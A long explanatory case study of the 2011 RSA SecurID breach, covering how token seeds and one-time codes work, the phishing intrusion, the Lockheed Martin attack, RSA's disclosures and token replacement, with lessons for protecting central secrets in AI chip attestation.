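# The 2011 RSA SecurID breach and the protection of central secrets in AI chip attestation and model access

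## How SecurID tokens worked and why the maker held their secrets

RSA SecurID checks the identity of people who log in to computer networks. Each user carries a token, usually a key fob with a small display, and logs in by typing the short number it shows, in most cases along with a personal identification number (PIN). On 17 March 2011 RSA, then the security division of the data-storage company EMC, announced that intruders had broken into its systems and taken information about SecurID. The break-in worried banks, governments and their contractors because RSA had made, and perhaps kept, the secrets on which their logins depended.

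The same worry arises wherever one organisation issues secrets that many others rely on, which now includes makers of AI chips and companies that sell access to AI models. How much a single theft exposes depends largely on who has to hold copies of which secrets. SecurID is a simple enough example to show this fully.

*Cryptanalysis of the Alleged SecurID Hash Function* (Biryukov, Lano and Preneel, 2003) dates SecurID's core function to 1985, about a quarter of a century before the theft, and credits it to John Brainard. The paper reports more than 12 million users in more than 8,000 companies, and names the White House and the CIA among the institutions that used SecurID. Sources disagree about how widely it was used in 2011. Dark Reading (2011) reported on 18 March that RSA had shipped some 25 million devices and, according to the market researcher IDC, held more than 70% of its market.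 Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack?* gives RSA's own figure as about 40 million tokens shipped. eWeek's *RSA will replace SecurID tokens in response to Lockheed Martin attack* gives an estimated 40 million in use, and a set of Boston University lecture slides, *The March 2011 RSA Hack*, gives over 40 million users. Because tokens expire and people lose them, the number in use should be lower than the number shipped, so Dark Reading's 25 million shipped is incompatible with eWeek's 40 million in use.

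### One login, step by step

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described the token in *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011), published the day after RSA's announcement. In his simplified account, a tamper-resistant case holds a display, a clock T, a secret key K and a keyed hash function H. A hash function scrambles its input into a fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly reverse. A keyed hash function also takes a secret as input, so only someone with the secret can produce the right output. Every 30 or 60 seconds, the token computes H(K, T) and displays the result, called the tokencode. K is the token's seed, a number unique to that token. Seeds were 128 bits long by 2011, according to *RSA compromise*, an analysis by the security firm Secureworks, which Sophos later bought.

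Suppose an employee wants to reach her company's network from home. She types her user name, her PIN and the tokencode on her fob. The company's server looks up her name in one database to find her token's serial number, then looks up the serial number in a second database to find the seed. It computes H(K, T) from the seed and the time on its own clock, and compares the result with the tokencode she typed. If the two match and the PIN is right, the server lets her in. The fob has no connection to the server, so the codes match only because both devices hold the same seed and keep roughly the same time.

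RSA never published H, but there is an open method with the same structure. *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005) specified a version that runs on a counter, and *TOTP* (M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues, 2011) replaced the counter with the time. In TOTP, T is the number of 30-second steps since the start of 1970. The method feeds K and T into a standard keyed hash, HMAC-SHA-1, which returns 20 bytes. It picks out four of those bytes, at a position determined by the last byte, drops one bit, reads the rest as a whole number and keeps the final six to eight digits. With the specification's test seed, 12345678901234567890, T is 1 at 59 seconds after the start of 1970 and the code is 94287082; a token with a six-digit display would show 287082. At 01:58:29 on 18 March 2005, the same seed gives 07081804. Two seconds later, the code is 14050471 because a new step has begun.

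An intruder is very unlikely to guess a six-digit code if the server limits the number of attempts. In 2005, M'Raihi and colleagues put the chance of success at about sv/10^d, where d is the number of digits, v is the number of attempts, and s is the number of neighbouring codes the server accepts to allow for a token slightly out of step. With six digits, ten attempts and three acceptable codes, the chance is 30 in a million.

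That estimate assumes a sound hash function, and the original SecurID function was not sound. Biryukov and colleagues studied code that someone had reverse-engineered and posted online in 2000. They found that long observation of a token's output could reveal the 64-bit key of the early tokens, and they recommended a more conventional function. Bellovin knew of this work but was not seriously worried that the thieves of 2011 might have learned H. He reasoned that any newer function would be stronger and that a competent designer follows the rule Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, which here means that security depends entirely on keeping K secret.

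### What the checker has to store

A website can check passwords without storing them. It can store a hash of each password, hash whatever the user types, and compare the two. A thief who copies the file must still guess the passwords. A tokencode server cannot work this way, because the user sends H(K, T) rather than K, and the server can repeat that calculation only if it has K. The token and the server must therefore both hold K, which makes it a shared secret. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its current authentication guidelines that the keys in users' devices are also present in the checking system, which must protect them from disclosure.

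A thief who copied the server's database in the example above would find the seed 12345678901234567890 in that token's row and would no longer need the token. M'Raihi and colleagues print the code that the test seed will produce on 11 October 2603 (65353130), and anyone with the seed can compute every code between now and then. As Sophos observes, a correct tokencode strictly proves only that somebody knows the seed and the algorithm, although it is supposed to prove that the user has the token.

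The thief would still need the token's user name and, where the customer requires one, the PIN. A copy of the customer's whole system would include the user name, but a copy of the maker's seeds might not, because the maker has no need to know which employee carries which token. The Secureworks analysts therefore listed three separate things that RSA might have lost: the seeds, the link from seeds to serial numbers, and the link from either of these to particular customers.

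Public-key cryptography removes the need for a shared secret. The user's device holds a private key, which makes signatures, and the server holds the matching public key, which can only check them. A private key used this way is called a signing key. At login, the server sends a fresh random number called a challenge, the device signs it, and the server checks the signature.

A toy version uses numbers small enough to check by hand. The server's record for the user consists of two public numbers, 33 and 3. The device's private number is 7. The server sends the challenge 5. The device raises 5 to the power 7, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 14. The server raises 14 to the power 3, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5. That is the challenge it sent, so the signature is good. A thief who copies the server's record has 33 and 3, enough to check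 signatures but not to make them. With numbers this small the thief could split 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the 7 from there. Real systems of this kind use numbers of several hundred digits, which no published method can split in any practical time. (The scheme is the RSA algorithm. Its inventors, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, also gave the company its initials, but SecurID tokencodes make no use of it.)

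NIST requires databases of shared secrets and of public keys to be protected against tampering, since an intruder who can write to the server's records could insert his own public key. Only the shared secrets must also be protected against reading. For its highest assurance level, NIST requires devices that log in by proving possession of a key to use public-key cryptography, so that a break-in at the server that checks logins does not expose users' secrets.

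Public-key login was decades old in 2011, but SecurID did not use it, for practical reasons. A signature runs to a hundred digits or more, which is too long to copy from a key fob by hand. The device would have to be plugged into the computer, which would then need suitable software. M'Raihi and colleagues wrote in 2005 that many organisations preferred one-time passwords because a device with no connection needs no software on the user's machine, so people can log in from a home computer or an internet kiosk. HITB's *Dan Kamsinky On The RSA SecurID Compromise* reproduces a comment in which the security researcher Dan Kaminsky made much the same point after the theft. He wrote that SecurID had succeeded by imitating passwords as closely as possible.

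### Where the seeds came from

A token and a server can share a seed only if someone supplies it to both, and for SecurID the manufacturer did. *Distributing token records* (Duane, Duane and colleagues, 2018), a patent that EMC filed in December 2011, describes the process. The maker programs each token with its own seed and puts a copy in a token record, along with the token's serial number and type. It then sends the records to the customer, in earlier years on CD-ROMs shipped with the tokens. According to RSA's product documentation page *Import a Token Record File*, the customer receives a file with one record for each token and loads it into its own server.

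By design, the factory handles every seed before it ends up in the token and on the customer's server. That server is a central secret store, meaning any one place that holds secrets on which the checking of many devices or users depends. If its secrets were stolen, the damage would be severe but limited to that customer. If the maker keeps copies of the seeds after shipping the tokens, it has a central secret store too, one that covers every customer. Customers can't protect the maker's store by being careful with their own records. One SecurID customer wrote in SecurityWeek that his team had always kept its token records offline and strictly limited access to the server.

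Factory seeding was a choice, since some vendors let customers seed tokens themselves. Jason Hart of CRYPTOCard, a competitor with a product to sell, wrote in ITPro's *Seeds of doubt* that most vendors seed tokens before they leave the factory, which leaves copies with the vendor, the customer and possibly the reseller. A handful let customers do the seeding, he wrote, so that no outsider ever has the data. Kaminsky, however, called the generation of keys at RSA's factory a necessary step, though one that allowed a break-in at RSA to harm its customers. Factory seeding is convenient because the customer can hand out fobs straight from the box, but the maker does not have to keep anything once the customer has its records.

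Bellovin took up the question of what a maker might keep, and why. He began with how the seeds come into being. The maker can draw each one at random, independently of all the others. Or it can compute them, as

K = G(K′, serial number),

where G is another hash function and K′ is a master secret that the maker guards closely. The second way is tempting for a manufacturer. It has to keep each seed matched to the right device through the whole production process, and with the formula it can recompute any seed from the number on the back of the token. The danger is that a thief with K′ can do so too. Whoever held K′ and knew which serial numbers a company had bought could rebuild that company's seeds without ever touching its network. Frequent changes of K′ would limit the damage to tokens made under the stolen value, and Bellovin thought a new K′ every day would be ideal, though he added that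 an intruder on the machine that holds it would defeat even that. Random seeds avoid the master secret but not the whole problem. The maker still has to store each seed with its token until both reach the customer, and a thief can go after that store instead.

M'Raihi and colleagues had already described both methods in their 2005 specification, which gives the derivation as K_i = SHA-1(MK, i), where MK is the master key and i is a public label such as the serial number. They noted an advantage that Bellovin did not mention, that a server able to recompute seeds when needed does not have to store a database of them that could be stolen. They also warned that an attacker who obtained the master key could rebuild every secret derived from it, and the operator would have to revoke them all.

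Their remedy was to use several master keys. Each token carries one secret from each key. The server uses only one active master key, and the operator keeps the others elsewhere, for example split into shares among several holders by a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the active key leaks, the operator switches to the next one and nobody has to replace a token. The master keys belong to whoever runs the checking service, and each service has its own, so a leak at one does not expose the others. Compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that one intrusion exposes only some of them, was a published option for tokens of this kind more than five years before the theft.

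The reason for a vendor to keep copies of the seeds is availability. If a customer loses its seed database, none of its users can log in, and RSA now warns customers that hardware tokens are useless without their records. Careful customers make backups, but many are not careful, and Bellovin thought a service in which the vendor held spare copies would tempt everyone concerned. A vendor could keep such copies encrypted and offline. He pointed out that a collection of old K′ values would be much harder to protect this way, because on any given day some customer will need one of them. He also noted that a customer asking for its backup has to prove its identity, and if it does so with a SecurID token, that check requires another database of seeds.

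RSA's own documents are consistent with its being able to resupply seeds in March 2011, but do not prove it. An undated RSA letter template lets a customer have the seed records for listed tokens or batches sent to a new person or address, though this might concern orders still on their way. In a notice issued after the theft, RSA said it would refuse requests for replacement records made more than 150 days after the original shipment, so it must have been able to meet requests for at least those 150 days.

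Bellovin wrote his note before RSA had said what was missing. He listed possibilities as questions that customers could put to any vendor, and stated twice that he was not accusing RSA of anything. He doubted that the trouble lay with master secrets or backups, because a sophisticated company would have seen those risks. He suspected the administrative software around the tokens, where an intruder could steal existing keys or insert new ones, and wrote that "you don't go through strong security, you go around it". Dark Reading reported that Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, had speculated to the New York Times that the thieves might have taken a master key. The evidence that came out later points to the seeds.

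### Certificates, hardware security modules and attestation

Public-key checking still requires a verifier (the party that does the checking) to know which public key belongs to which device, and nobody can deliver millions of keys by hand to every verifier in the world. The usual solution is a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device or party. A certificate authority signs it, and the verifier checks the signature with the authority's own public key. That key may have a certificate from a higher authority, and so on, forming a certificate chain up to a root key that the verifier has had on file from the start. For example, the authority for a chip model might sign each chip's certificate, and the manufacturer's root key might sign that authority's certificate. The verifier can then check any number of chips with one stored public root key. But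 anyone who steals an authority's signing key can issue certificates for devices that do not exist, and verifiers will accept them until they learn to reject the authority's key. Telling verifiers to reject it is called revocation, and it also hurts honest users, whose certificates depend on the same key.

Because so much depends on a few signing keys, their owners commonly keep them in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that uses keys without releasing them. A server sends the module a document and gets back a signature. M'Raihi and colleagues required a tamper-resistant device for any master key from which a system derives seeds, and the EMC patent describes a similar pocket-sized device that generates its own key pair and releases only the public key. These devices protect keys against copying. An intruder who takes over a server with permission to use the module may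 still be able to obtain signatures, but only while the access lasts. With a copy of the key, he could go on signing from anywhere, long after the owner had removed him from the network.

Attestation uses the same tools to verify a chip's identity and the software it has loaded. Each chip holds a device identity key, a private key unique to that chip, and records a hash of the software it loads at startup. A verifier sends a random challenge, and the chip signs a statement containing the challenge, its identity and the recorded hash. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root, and compares the hash with those of trusted software. Makers of AI chips now build this in, though their designs differ. The main improvement on SecurID is that the verifier's records hold no secret worth stealing. The remaining secrets are the key in each chip and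 the signing keys of the manufacturer's certificate authority. A third kind exists only if the manufacturer generates the device keys itself, or derives them from a master secret, and keeps what it needs to reproduce them. Its archive would then have the same weakness as a token maker's store of seeds.

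## The theft and its use against a defence contractor, March to June 2011

RSA explained in a blog post by Uri Rivner on 1 April 2011, two weeks after it announced the theft, that the intruders had got in by e-mail. According to the passages that Breaking Defense reproduced, the attacker sent two different messages over two days to two small groups of employees, none of them in especially prominent posts. The subject line was "2011 Recruitment Plan". One employee retrieved the message from the junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which exploited an unpatched flaw in Adobe's Flash software to install a back door. Rivner thought the attacker had probably picked the targets from social networking sites, according to Wanner's (2011) summary of the post in *RSA/EMC*.

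The main source for what happened next is a telephone briefing that Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, gave to security analysts the same day. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner was on the call, and eWeek's *RSA's SecurID Breach Started with Phishing Email* (2011) relays her account. The intruders collected employees' credentials and worked their way up to accounts with access to the system they wanted. They then began sending files to a computer they controlled at an outside hosting company. At that point RSA noticed them through NetWitness, a network-monitoring product. Litan gave RSA some credit for this but noted that the product's warning scores had not been high enough to make anyone stop the attack at once. RSA was vague about when the e-mails went out and how long the intruders had been inside. Jon Oltsik, another analyst on the call, thought it was likely several months.

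Coviello emphasised that RSA had detected the breach itself. In his *Written Testimony* (Coviello, 2011) to the House intelligence committee on 4 October, he cited a Verizon study in which 86% of victims had learned of a breach from somebody else, such as the police or a customer. RSA found its intruders while they were still at work. Files were already leaving, so this was too late to save the SecurID data, but it allowed RSA to warn its customers. Had the theft gone unnoticed, the thieves could have used the data against companies that had no reason to look for them.

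### The announcement of 17 March

The warning came in two documents, an open letter from Coviello and a note to customers headed "Required Actions for SecurID Installations". EMC (2011) attached both to a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which it told investors that it expected no material effect on its results.

Coviello disclosed that the attackers had extracted "certain information" from RSA's systems, some of it about SecurID, but neither document listed what they had taken. RSA was confident that this information did not allow "a successful direct attack on any of our RSA SecurID customers". It could, however, make a customer's login system less effective "as part of a broader attack". Coviello did not believe that the intruders had obtained personal data about customers or employees, and he had no evidence that the theft had similarly affected the security of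 RSA's other products.

RSA's note to customers made nine general recommendations. It urged them to enforce strong password and PIN policies, teach employees not to give credentials to callers or correspondents, check whether their help desks were revealing facts useful to an impostor, and watch for changes in users' privileges. None concerned the tokens themselves, though RSA linked to separate guides for its products. The Secureworks analysts, whose work Sophos now publishes, classed the advice as ordinary best practice that addressed no new risk. In hindsight, however, several of the recommendations were relevant to a specific risk, because they protected the facts about a user that a thief would need in addition to RSA's data.

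RSA nearly stated this on 21 March, in a second note and a list of questions and answers that only customers could open. *RSA Releases (Almost) More Information* (Rich, 2011) quotes the central passage, in which RSA wrote that an attacker would need several pieces of information about "the token, the customer, the individual users and their PINs", and that RSA never held some of them.

### What a thief with the seeds would still lack

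Even if the thieves had taken every seed RSA held, they would still have lacked the user names, the PINs and the record of who had which token. Customers held all of these. Their administrators handed out the tokens, and users chose their PINs when they first logged in with a token. The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011) compared the thieves to someone who has found a huge ring of keys but does not know which doors they open.

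The protection this gave depended on how the thief tried to get the rest. Guessing was unlikely to work if the customer took simple precautions. Rich recommended locking an account after about three failed attempts, which would give a thief a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing a randomly chosen four-digit PIN. Some customers did not require PINs, and Rich advised them to consider disabling accounts without one.

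Stealing the missing facts was far more promising. People type their user names and PINs into computers, and an attacker can collect both by breaking into the computer or luring the user to a false login page. The Secureworks analysts warned that a thief who didn't know which token a user had might be able to work out which seed it held by observing a few of the user's logins. They advised customers to send codes only over encrypted connections and to teach employees which systems would legitimately ask for them.

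In Redmond Magazine's *RSA Issues Customer Guidelines* (2011), Verizon researcher Russ Cooper supported RSA's position that even the worst case allowed no direct attack, because the thieves "would still have to compromise a user in some significant way". He compared the loss to taking a couple of nines off the end of 99.999% reliability. That estimate of the loss seems right for an attacker who has to guess, but much too low for one who is good at tricking employees. A token is meant to make a stolen password useless on its own. Once a thief can compute the tokencodes, the PIN is the only secret left, and the thieves had broken into RSA by tricking an employee.

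### The attack on Lockheed Martin

The first confirmed use of the stolen data came about nine weeks later. *Lockheed Martin investigates possible link between cyber attack and RSA data breach* (Vumetric, 2011) reports that on 21 May intruders attacked the network of Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor that makes fighter aircraft and spy satellites. The company called the attack "significant and tenacious", said that its security team had detected it "almost immediately", and reported no loss of personal data about customers, projects or employees. *Lockheed attack highlights rise in cyber espionage* (Cutter and Baldor, 2011) reports that the Department of Homeland Security agreed that Lockheed had stopped the attack before the intruders could steal anything critical. At the end of May, Lockheed and RSA were still trying to establish whether the intruders had used the data stolen in March.

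RSA confirmed on 2 June that the stolen information had been used in an attempted attack on Lockheed. Lockheed told reporters by e-mail that the theft from RSA was "a direct contributing factor". According to The Register, government and industry officials told the New York Times that the hackers had combined some of the stolen information with other techniques to "piece together the coded password" of a contractor with access to Lockheed's system. On 6 June Coviello wrote to all customers, calling the stolen information "an element of an attempted broader attack" on Lockheed and offering many of them replacement tokens. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011) prints the letter in full.

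Steve Adegbite, Lockheed's director of cybersecurity, gave a fuller account at a conference in Puerto Rico in February 2013. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) reports that the intruder logged in with the valid credentials of one of Lockheed's business partners, "including the user's SecurID token". Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, on the same talk, adds that the attackers had first broken into a supplier and then entered Lockheed's network as an authenticated user.

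"We almost missed it," Adegbite said. The security team at first took the intruder for a new member of the department. His behaviour after the login gave him away. He repeatedly tried and failed to open resources, looked for data unrelated to the job of the person he was impersonating, and tried to move data out in stages. Lockheed watched him for a while and then shut him out. Its systems also refuse data to authenticated users who have no valid reason to see it. According to Adegbite, Lockheed lost no information.

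Lockheed said in its 2011 account that it detected the attack "almost immediately", but in its 2013 account that it "almost missed" the attack. The accounts may differ because they served different purposes. In 2011 the company wanted to reassure its customers, and in 2013 Adegbite was explaining the merits of an expensive defence system that Lockheed had built. In both accounts, the login check failed and Lockheed caught the intruder by other means.

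The order of events also fits an attack using stolen seeds. A seed thief would still have needed a real user's name and PIN, which a break-in at the supplier could provide but RSA's records could not. Neither report explains how the intruders found the right seed for that user.

Dark Reading's article mentions another attempted attack on Lockheed at around the same time and adds that, according to Adegbite, Lockheed never confirmed that "it" resulted from the RSA breach. "It" appears to mean this other attack, since Lockheed had confirmed in June 2011 that the first was linked to the breach.

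Lockheed also drew criticism. Rick Moy, chief executive of the testing company NSS Labs, said in ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) that Lockheed had had more than two months to change its tokens and had chosen to do very little. His criticism has some merit, since independent specialists had been telling customers to assume the worst since March. But RSA had told the same customers that no direct attack was possible, and had not told them that their seeds had been stolen. Coviello wrote in June that RSA had been replacing tokens in the defence sector on an accelerated timetable, but he did not say whether Lockheed had received any before 21 May.

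### RSA's assurance about direct attacks

Whether the Lockheed case refuted RSA's assurance of 17 March depends on the meaning of "direct". If a direct attack uses only the stolen data, RSA was right, because the intruders also needed a real user's credentials. Coviello held to this reading in June, when he wrote that the attack on Lockheed did not reflect any new threat or vulnerability in SecurID technology.

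On that reading, though, the assurance was of little use. A customer in March wanted to know whether a stolen password and PIN would now let an intruder in, which is what tokens exist to prevent. At Lockheed, an intruder who had RSA's data and a partner's credentials did get in. RSA could still call the attack unsuccessful because he apparently left with nothing, but that was due to Lockheed's monitoring, not SecurID.

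RSA defended its silence by saying that more detail would put customers at further risk. Rich thought this made no sense, because the attackers already knew what they had and only the customers did not. A reader of his post replied that the thieves might not know whose seeds they held, but thought this unlikely. Even then, the reader added, RSA could announce what share of the seeds had been stolen and speak privately to the affected customers. RSA's caution would have been reasonable if the thieves had only an unlabelled list, but the Lockheed attack made that hard to believe, since they had evidently matched at least one seed to one user.

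The consultant Jeffrey Carr went further in *Breach of Trust* (Carr, 2011), accusing RSA of trying to hide the scale of the theft. He noticed that in March Coviello had described the stolen information as only partly about SecurID, whereas in June Coviello mentioned SecurID alone. Carr concluded that the theft extended to other security products. The March wording does imply that the intruders took something besides SecurID data, but this could have been almost anything, and RSA had reported no sign of harm to users of its other products.

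Carr's main evidence was RSA's list of questions and answers for customers. RSA answered the question "Have my SecurID token records been taken?" by saying that an attacker would also need information that only customers held. Carr read this as an admission that the attackers "took everything" on RSA's side. That does not follow, because they could have taken only part of what RSA held. Carr was still right to draw attention to the answer, because RSA could have said "no" if the records had been safe, and it had a strong commercial reason to do so.

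### What the thieves took

RSA and Lockheed between them established that the thieves took information about SecurID and that this information helped somebody log in at Lockheed. Any more specific claims are inferences.

From the first day, observers suggested several things the thieves might have taken. The Register's *RSA breach leaks data for hacking SecurID tokens* listed the seeds, source code that might reveal weaknesses, and private keys that might let a thief imitate RSA's servers or register new tokens. The Secureworks analysts added information about flaws in the algorithm to the list. They said they were theorising, and advised customers to assume that the thieves had the seeds and knew which customers the seeds belonged to.

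Rich narrowed the list using RSA's advice to customers. If the thieves had learned how to break the checking server, RSA could not truthfully have written that any attacker would need the users' PINs, and it would have had little reason to recommend longer ones. That left the token records "or something similar". The argument relies on RSA having chosen its words carefully, which it very probably did because lawyers and regulators would read them.

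The Lockheed attack greatly strengthened the case that the seeds had been stolen. In *Lockheed Martin and RSA Tokens* (Ullrich, 2011), Johannes Ullrich of the training organisation SANS reasoned on 30 May that if somebody had emulated a token, the breach must have leaked enough to predict the number on a particular token. An intruder could also capture a valid code as the user typed it and use it before it expired. But that would have required nothing from RSA, and both RSA and Lockheed had stated that RSA's data contributed to the attack. In June, the Secureworks analysts wrote in Sophos' *Recent Events Cause Re-assessment of SecurID Integrity* (2011) of "growing evidence" that the seeds were no longer secret, "although not yet directly confirmed by RSA".

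RSA's decision to replace tokens also suggests that seeds were stolen. Each new token comes with a new seed, so replacement is the right response to a theft of seeds. It would do nothing about stolen server code, and it would not help against a weak algorithm unless the new tokens used a different one. Coviello insisted that there was nothing wrong with the technology.

RSA did not confirm the inference in 2011. In his October testimony, Coviello again referred only to "certain information". A week later in London, according to Silicon UK's *RSA Says SecurID Was Hacked By A 'Nation State'*, he played down reports that the thieves had taken seed values. Threatpost's reporter stated as fact, in an article on Lockheed, that the attackers had obtained the seed database, but Adegbite does not say this in any of the remarks quoted there.

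General Keith Alexander, head of both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, was the most senior official to describe the theft in public, but his account does not entirely fit the other evidence. He testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 27 March 2012. His prepared *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012) said that intruders had "compromised the security of the algorithm" in RSA's tokens, that attackers had used "counterfeit credentials" against a defence contractor, and that they had exploited "stolen certificates". At the hearing, he said that the attackers took "many of those certifications and underlying software" and that RSA was "replacing all those certificates" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012).

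Alexander was most likely using "certificates" loosely for the tokens or the records behind them. He also told the senators that RSA was replacing the "certificates" in order of priority, starting with the Defense Department and others, and RSA was replacing tokens. Taken literally, his account would describe a different theft, because SecurID tokencodes involve no certificates and the algorithm, which many of RSA's partners already had, is no use without a seed. "Counterfeit credentials" is a fair description of codes that a thief computes from a stolen seed.

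The "underlying software" is harder to explain away. The thieves may also have copied program code, which was on the Secureworks list, and doing so would be compatible with a theft of seeds. Alexander gave no details that would settle the question.

The thieves very probably took seeds. It is much less clear how many they took, or whether they also learned from RSA's files which customer had which tokens. Ullrich thought the leaked data might have identified the company, or even the user, that received each token. RSA must at least have known where it was shipping its products.

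### Reports of other victims

The press named two more defence contractors in the same weeks. eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens* quotes an internal memo, obtained by Wired, from L-3 Communications, a supplier of surveillance and communications equipment. An L-3 executive wrote on 6 April that attackers had "actively targeted" the company with "penetration attacks leveraging the compromised information". This was less than three weeks after RSA's announcement and more than six weeks before the attack on Lockheed. The executive did not explain why L-3 blamed the SecurID data or make clear whether the attackers had got in.

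The evidence about Northrop Grumman is weaker. Fox News reported that the company shut down remote access to its network without warning on 26 May, and eWeek inferred that it "may also have been hacked". The shutdown might have been a response to an attack or a precaution after the news about Lockheed. eWeek's headline goes well beyond its article by stating that attackers had already hacked both firms with cloned tokens.

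Coviello told the House committee in October that RSA knew of "only one instance" in which anyone had indicated that the stolen information was a factor in an attack, and that the organisation concerned had reported the attack as unsuccessful. Raywood (2011), in *RSA attacked by two groups*, also quoted him as saying in London that there had been no successful attacks using the information. Alexander's written testimony conflicts with this. He wrote that intruders had breached the systems of "some non-DoD users" soon after the theft, although elsewhere in it he mentioned "at least one" contractor. He reported no related intrusions into the Defense Department's own networks, and partly credited his command, which had overseen the replacement of every RSA token there.

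Some of the disagreement is about words, because an attack in which the intruder enters a network but takes nothing can be called either a breach or a failed attack. But the accounts also disagree in substance about the number of victims. Coviello could speak only about cases RSA knew of, and a contractor doing secret work had good reasons to keep quiet. Alexander was better placed to hear of such cases, but he did not name any. Lockheed is the only victim that both RSA and the company itself confirmed at the time.

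### Who was responsible

Speculation that China was responsible began within days. Coviello had called the intrusion an "advanced persistent threat", a term for patient and well-funded intruders. Rich believed that RSA was using the term in its strict sense and took it to mean China, while noting that nobody had confirmed this. The Washington Times (2011) reported that neither RSA nor Lockheed had accused China by 1 June. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Wang Baodong, told the paper that making "unwarranted allegations" was irresponsible and that China was itself a victim of such attacks.

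RSA first hinted publicly at a motive in the June letter, where Coviello wrote that features of the attack pointed to someone who wanted a means of reaching defence secrets and related intellectual property, rather than money or publicity. He thought the choice of Lockheed supported this. The Finnish security company F-Secure later summarised the prevailing theory, that a state had wanted to get into defence contractors, had found SecurID tokens in its way, and had broken into RSA to get past them.

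In October, at its London conference, RSA blamed a state but would not say which. Dark Reading's *RSA Pins SecurID Attacks On Nation State* (2011) quotes Coviello as describing "two individual groups from one nation state, one supporting the other". eWeek's *RSA Blames SecurID Breach on Two Attacker Groups, Unnamed Country* (2011) reports that the two groups had not worked together before. According to Redmond Magazine's *Blame on China for RSA Hack* (2011), Coviello suspected a state because of the skill and resources that the attack required. Yet the phishing e-mail had been simple enough for RSA's own junk filter to catch, so his argument must rest mostly on the unpatched Flash flaw and on what the intruders did once inside. RSA's president, Tom Heiser, said that the trail became too diffuse for RSA to be sure that the country it implicated was really directing the attack, according to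 Silicon UK.

Alexander came closest to naming China officially. Senator Carl Levin asked him for examples of technology stolen from defence contractors, particularly through Chinese espionage. Alexander replied that the Chinese were stealing a great deal and that he could not go into specifics, but that there were "some very public ones", of which RSA was the most recent. Breaking Defense and Dark Reading's *NSA Chief China Behind RSA Attacks* both reported this as confirmation that China was responsible. That is the natural reading, though in his answer Alexander called the thieves only "the exploiters", and he named no country in his written statement on the theft. His answer makes Chinese responsibility probable, because the head of the National Security Agency is unlikely to have picked that example by accident, but he offered the senators no evidence for it in open session.

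## Replacing the tokens and dividing the secrets, 2011 to 2013

SecurID customers could not change a stolen seed, because the factory had programmed it into a sealed fob. They had to replace the fob. RSA had to make a new one with a new seed, and the customer had to load the new record into its server, get the fob to the right employee and disable the old fob. By contrast, a company that loses its password file can make every user choose a new password the same day.

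In March, Route Fifty's *After hack, security of RSA SecurID tokens in the hands of customers* (2011) reported that RSA had temporarily stopped distributing tokens and told customers to protect the information they held about tokens in use. RSA described the pause as normal procedure while it secured its systems. The halt would also have made sense if the thieves had the seeds of unshipped tokens, since shipping those would have added to the number that needed replacing.

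### Who got new tokens, and when

In the letter of 6 June that Finextra printed, RSA offered new tokens to customers with "concentrated user bases", typically companies protecting their networks and intellectual property. It offered help with risk-based authentication to customers with many scattered users, typically banks protecting online transactions. Risk-based authentication compares each login with the user's normal behaviour, such as their usual device and location, and requires more proof of identity if something looks odd. *RSA Offers to Replace Tokens* (Ullrich, 2011) called it additional authentication monitoring.

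A bank can install monitoring software on its own servers much more easily than it can post a million fobs. But monitoring leaves a stolen seed valid and works only if the bank notices the thief using it. This was probably an acceptable risk for a bank, provided the thieves wanted defence secrets, as RSA said, and did not pass the seeds on to anyone who wanted money.

The division between the two groups was not strict. Coviello told the Wall Street Journal that RSA was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have", according to *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011). Ullrich understood the offer to cover even customers whom RSA considered safe, but noted that RSA had not explained how the exchange would work or how long it would take.

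The wider offer came 81 days after the announcement of 17 March. RSA had already been replacing tokens in the defence sector, but it approached other customers only after confirming that its data had been used in the attack on Lockheed Martin. EMC, RSA's parent company, told investors in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2011, that it had expanded the programme because of "heightened customer concerns". It attributed these to press coverage of the attack on its defence customer and of attacks on other well-known organisations.

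This explanation does not justify the delay. RSA's customers were more worried by June, but the stolen seeds were just as usable in March, when RSA already knew what it had lost. Bobby Kuzma, whose firm sold security products, told eWeek that RSA should have replaced the tokens immediately. A customer who also supplied SecurID tokens to banks and insurers graded RSA's response no better than a D in SecurityWeek's *Three Lessons from the RSA Hack, from a Customer's Perspective*, partly for the same reason. The best defence of RSA is that it could not make tens of millions of tokens at once, and that it was sensible to serve the likeliest targets first. That would explain why other customers had to wait, but not why RSA let them believe they didn't need replacements.

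Alexander told the Senate that Cyber Command had recognised the danger immediately, warned the networks at risk, and then directed the replacement of all RSA tokens throughout the US Department of Defense. Lockheed also decided to replace all of its tokens. In a statement quoted in Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*, the company mentioned its "early actions" to do so, which suggests that it had started before RSA's general offer.

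### What the replacement cost

EMC recorded a charge of $66.3 million in the second quarter of 2011 for expanding the programme, on top of remediation costs it had booked in the first quarter. RSA's revenue for the whole year rose by 13.5%, from $729.4 million to $828.2 million, but the cost of producing what it sold rose by 61.4%. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after that cost, fell from 69.6% to 56.8%.

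These figures allow a rough estimate of the total cost. At its 2010 margin, RSA would have kept about $576 million of its 2011 revenue, but it kept $470.5 million, or $106 million less. EMC attributed the lower margin to remediation costs in the two quarters. If little else affected the margin, remediation cost about $106 million, which is about $40 million more than the second-quarter charge. RSA probably incurred much of that $40 million in the first quarter. eWeek reported that RSA's margin that quarter was 54.1%, down from 67.6% a year before, although RSA had announced the theft only two weeks before the quarter ended.

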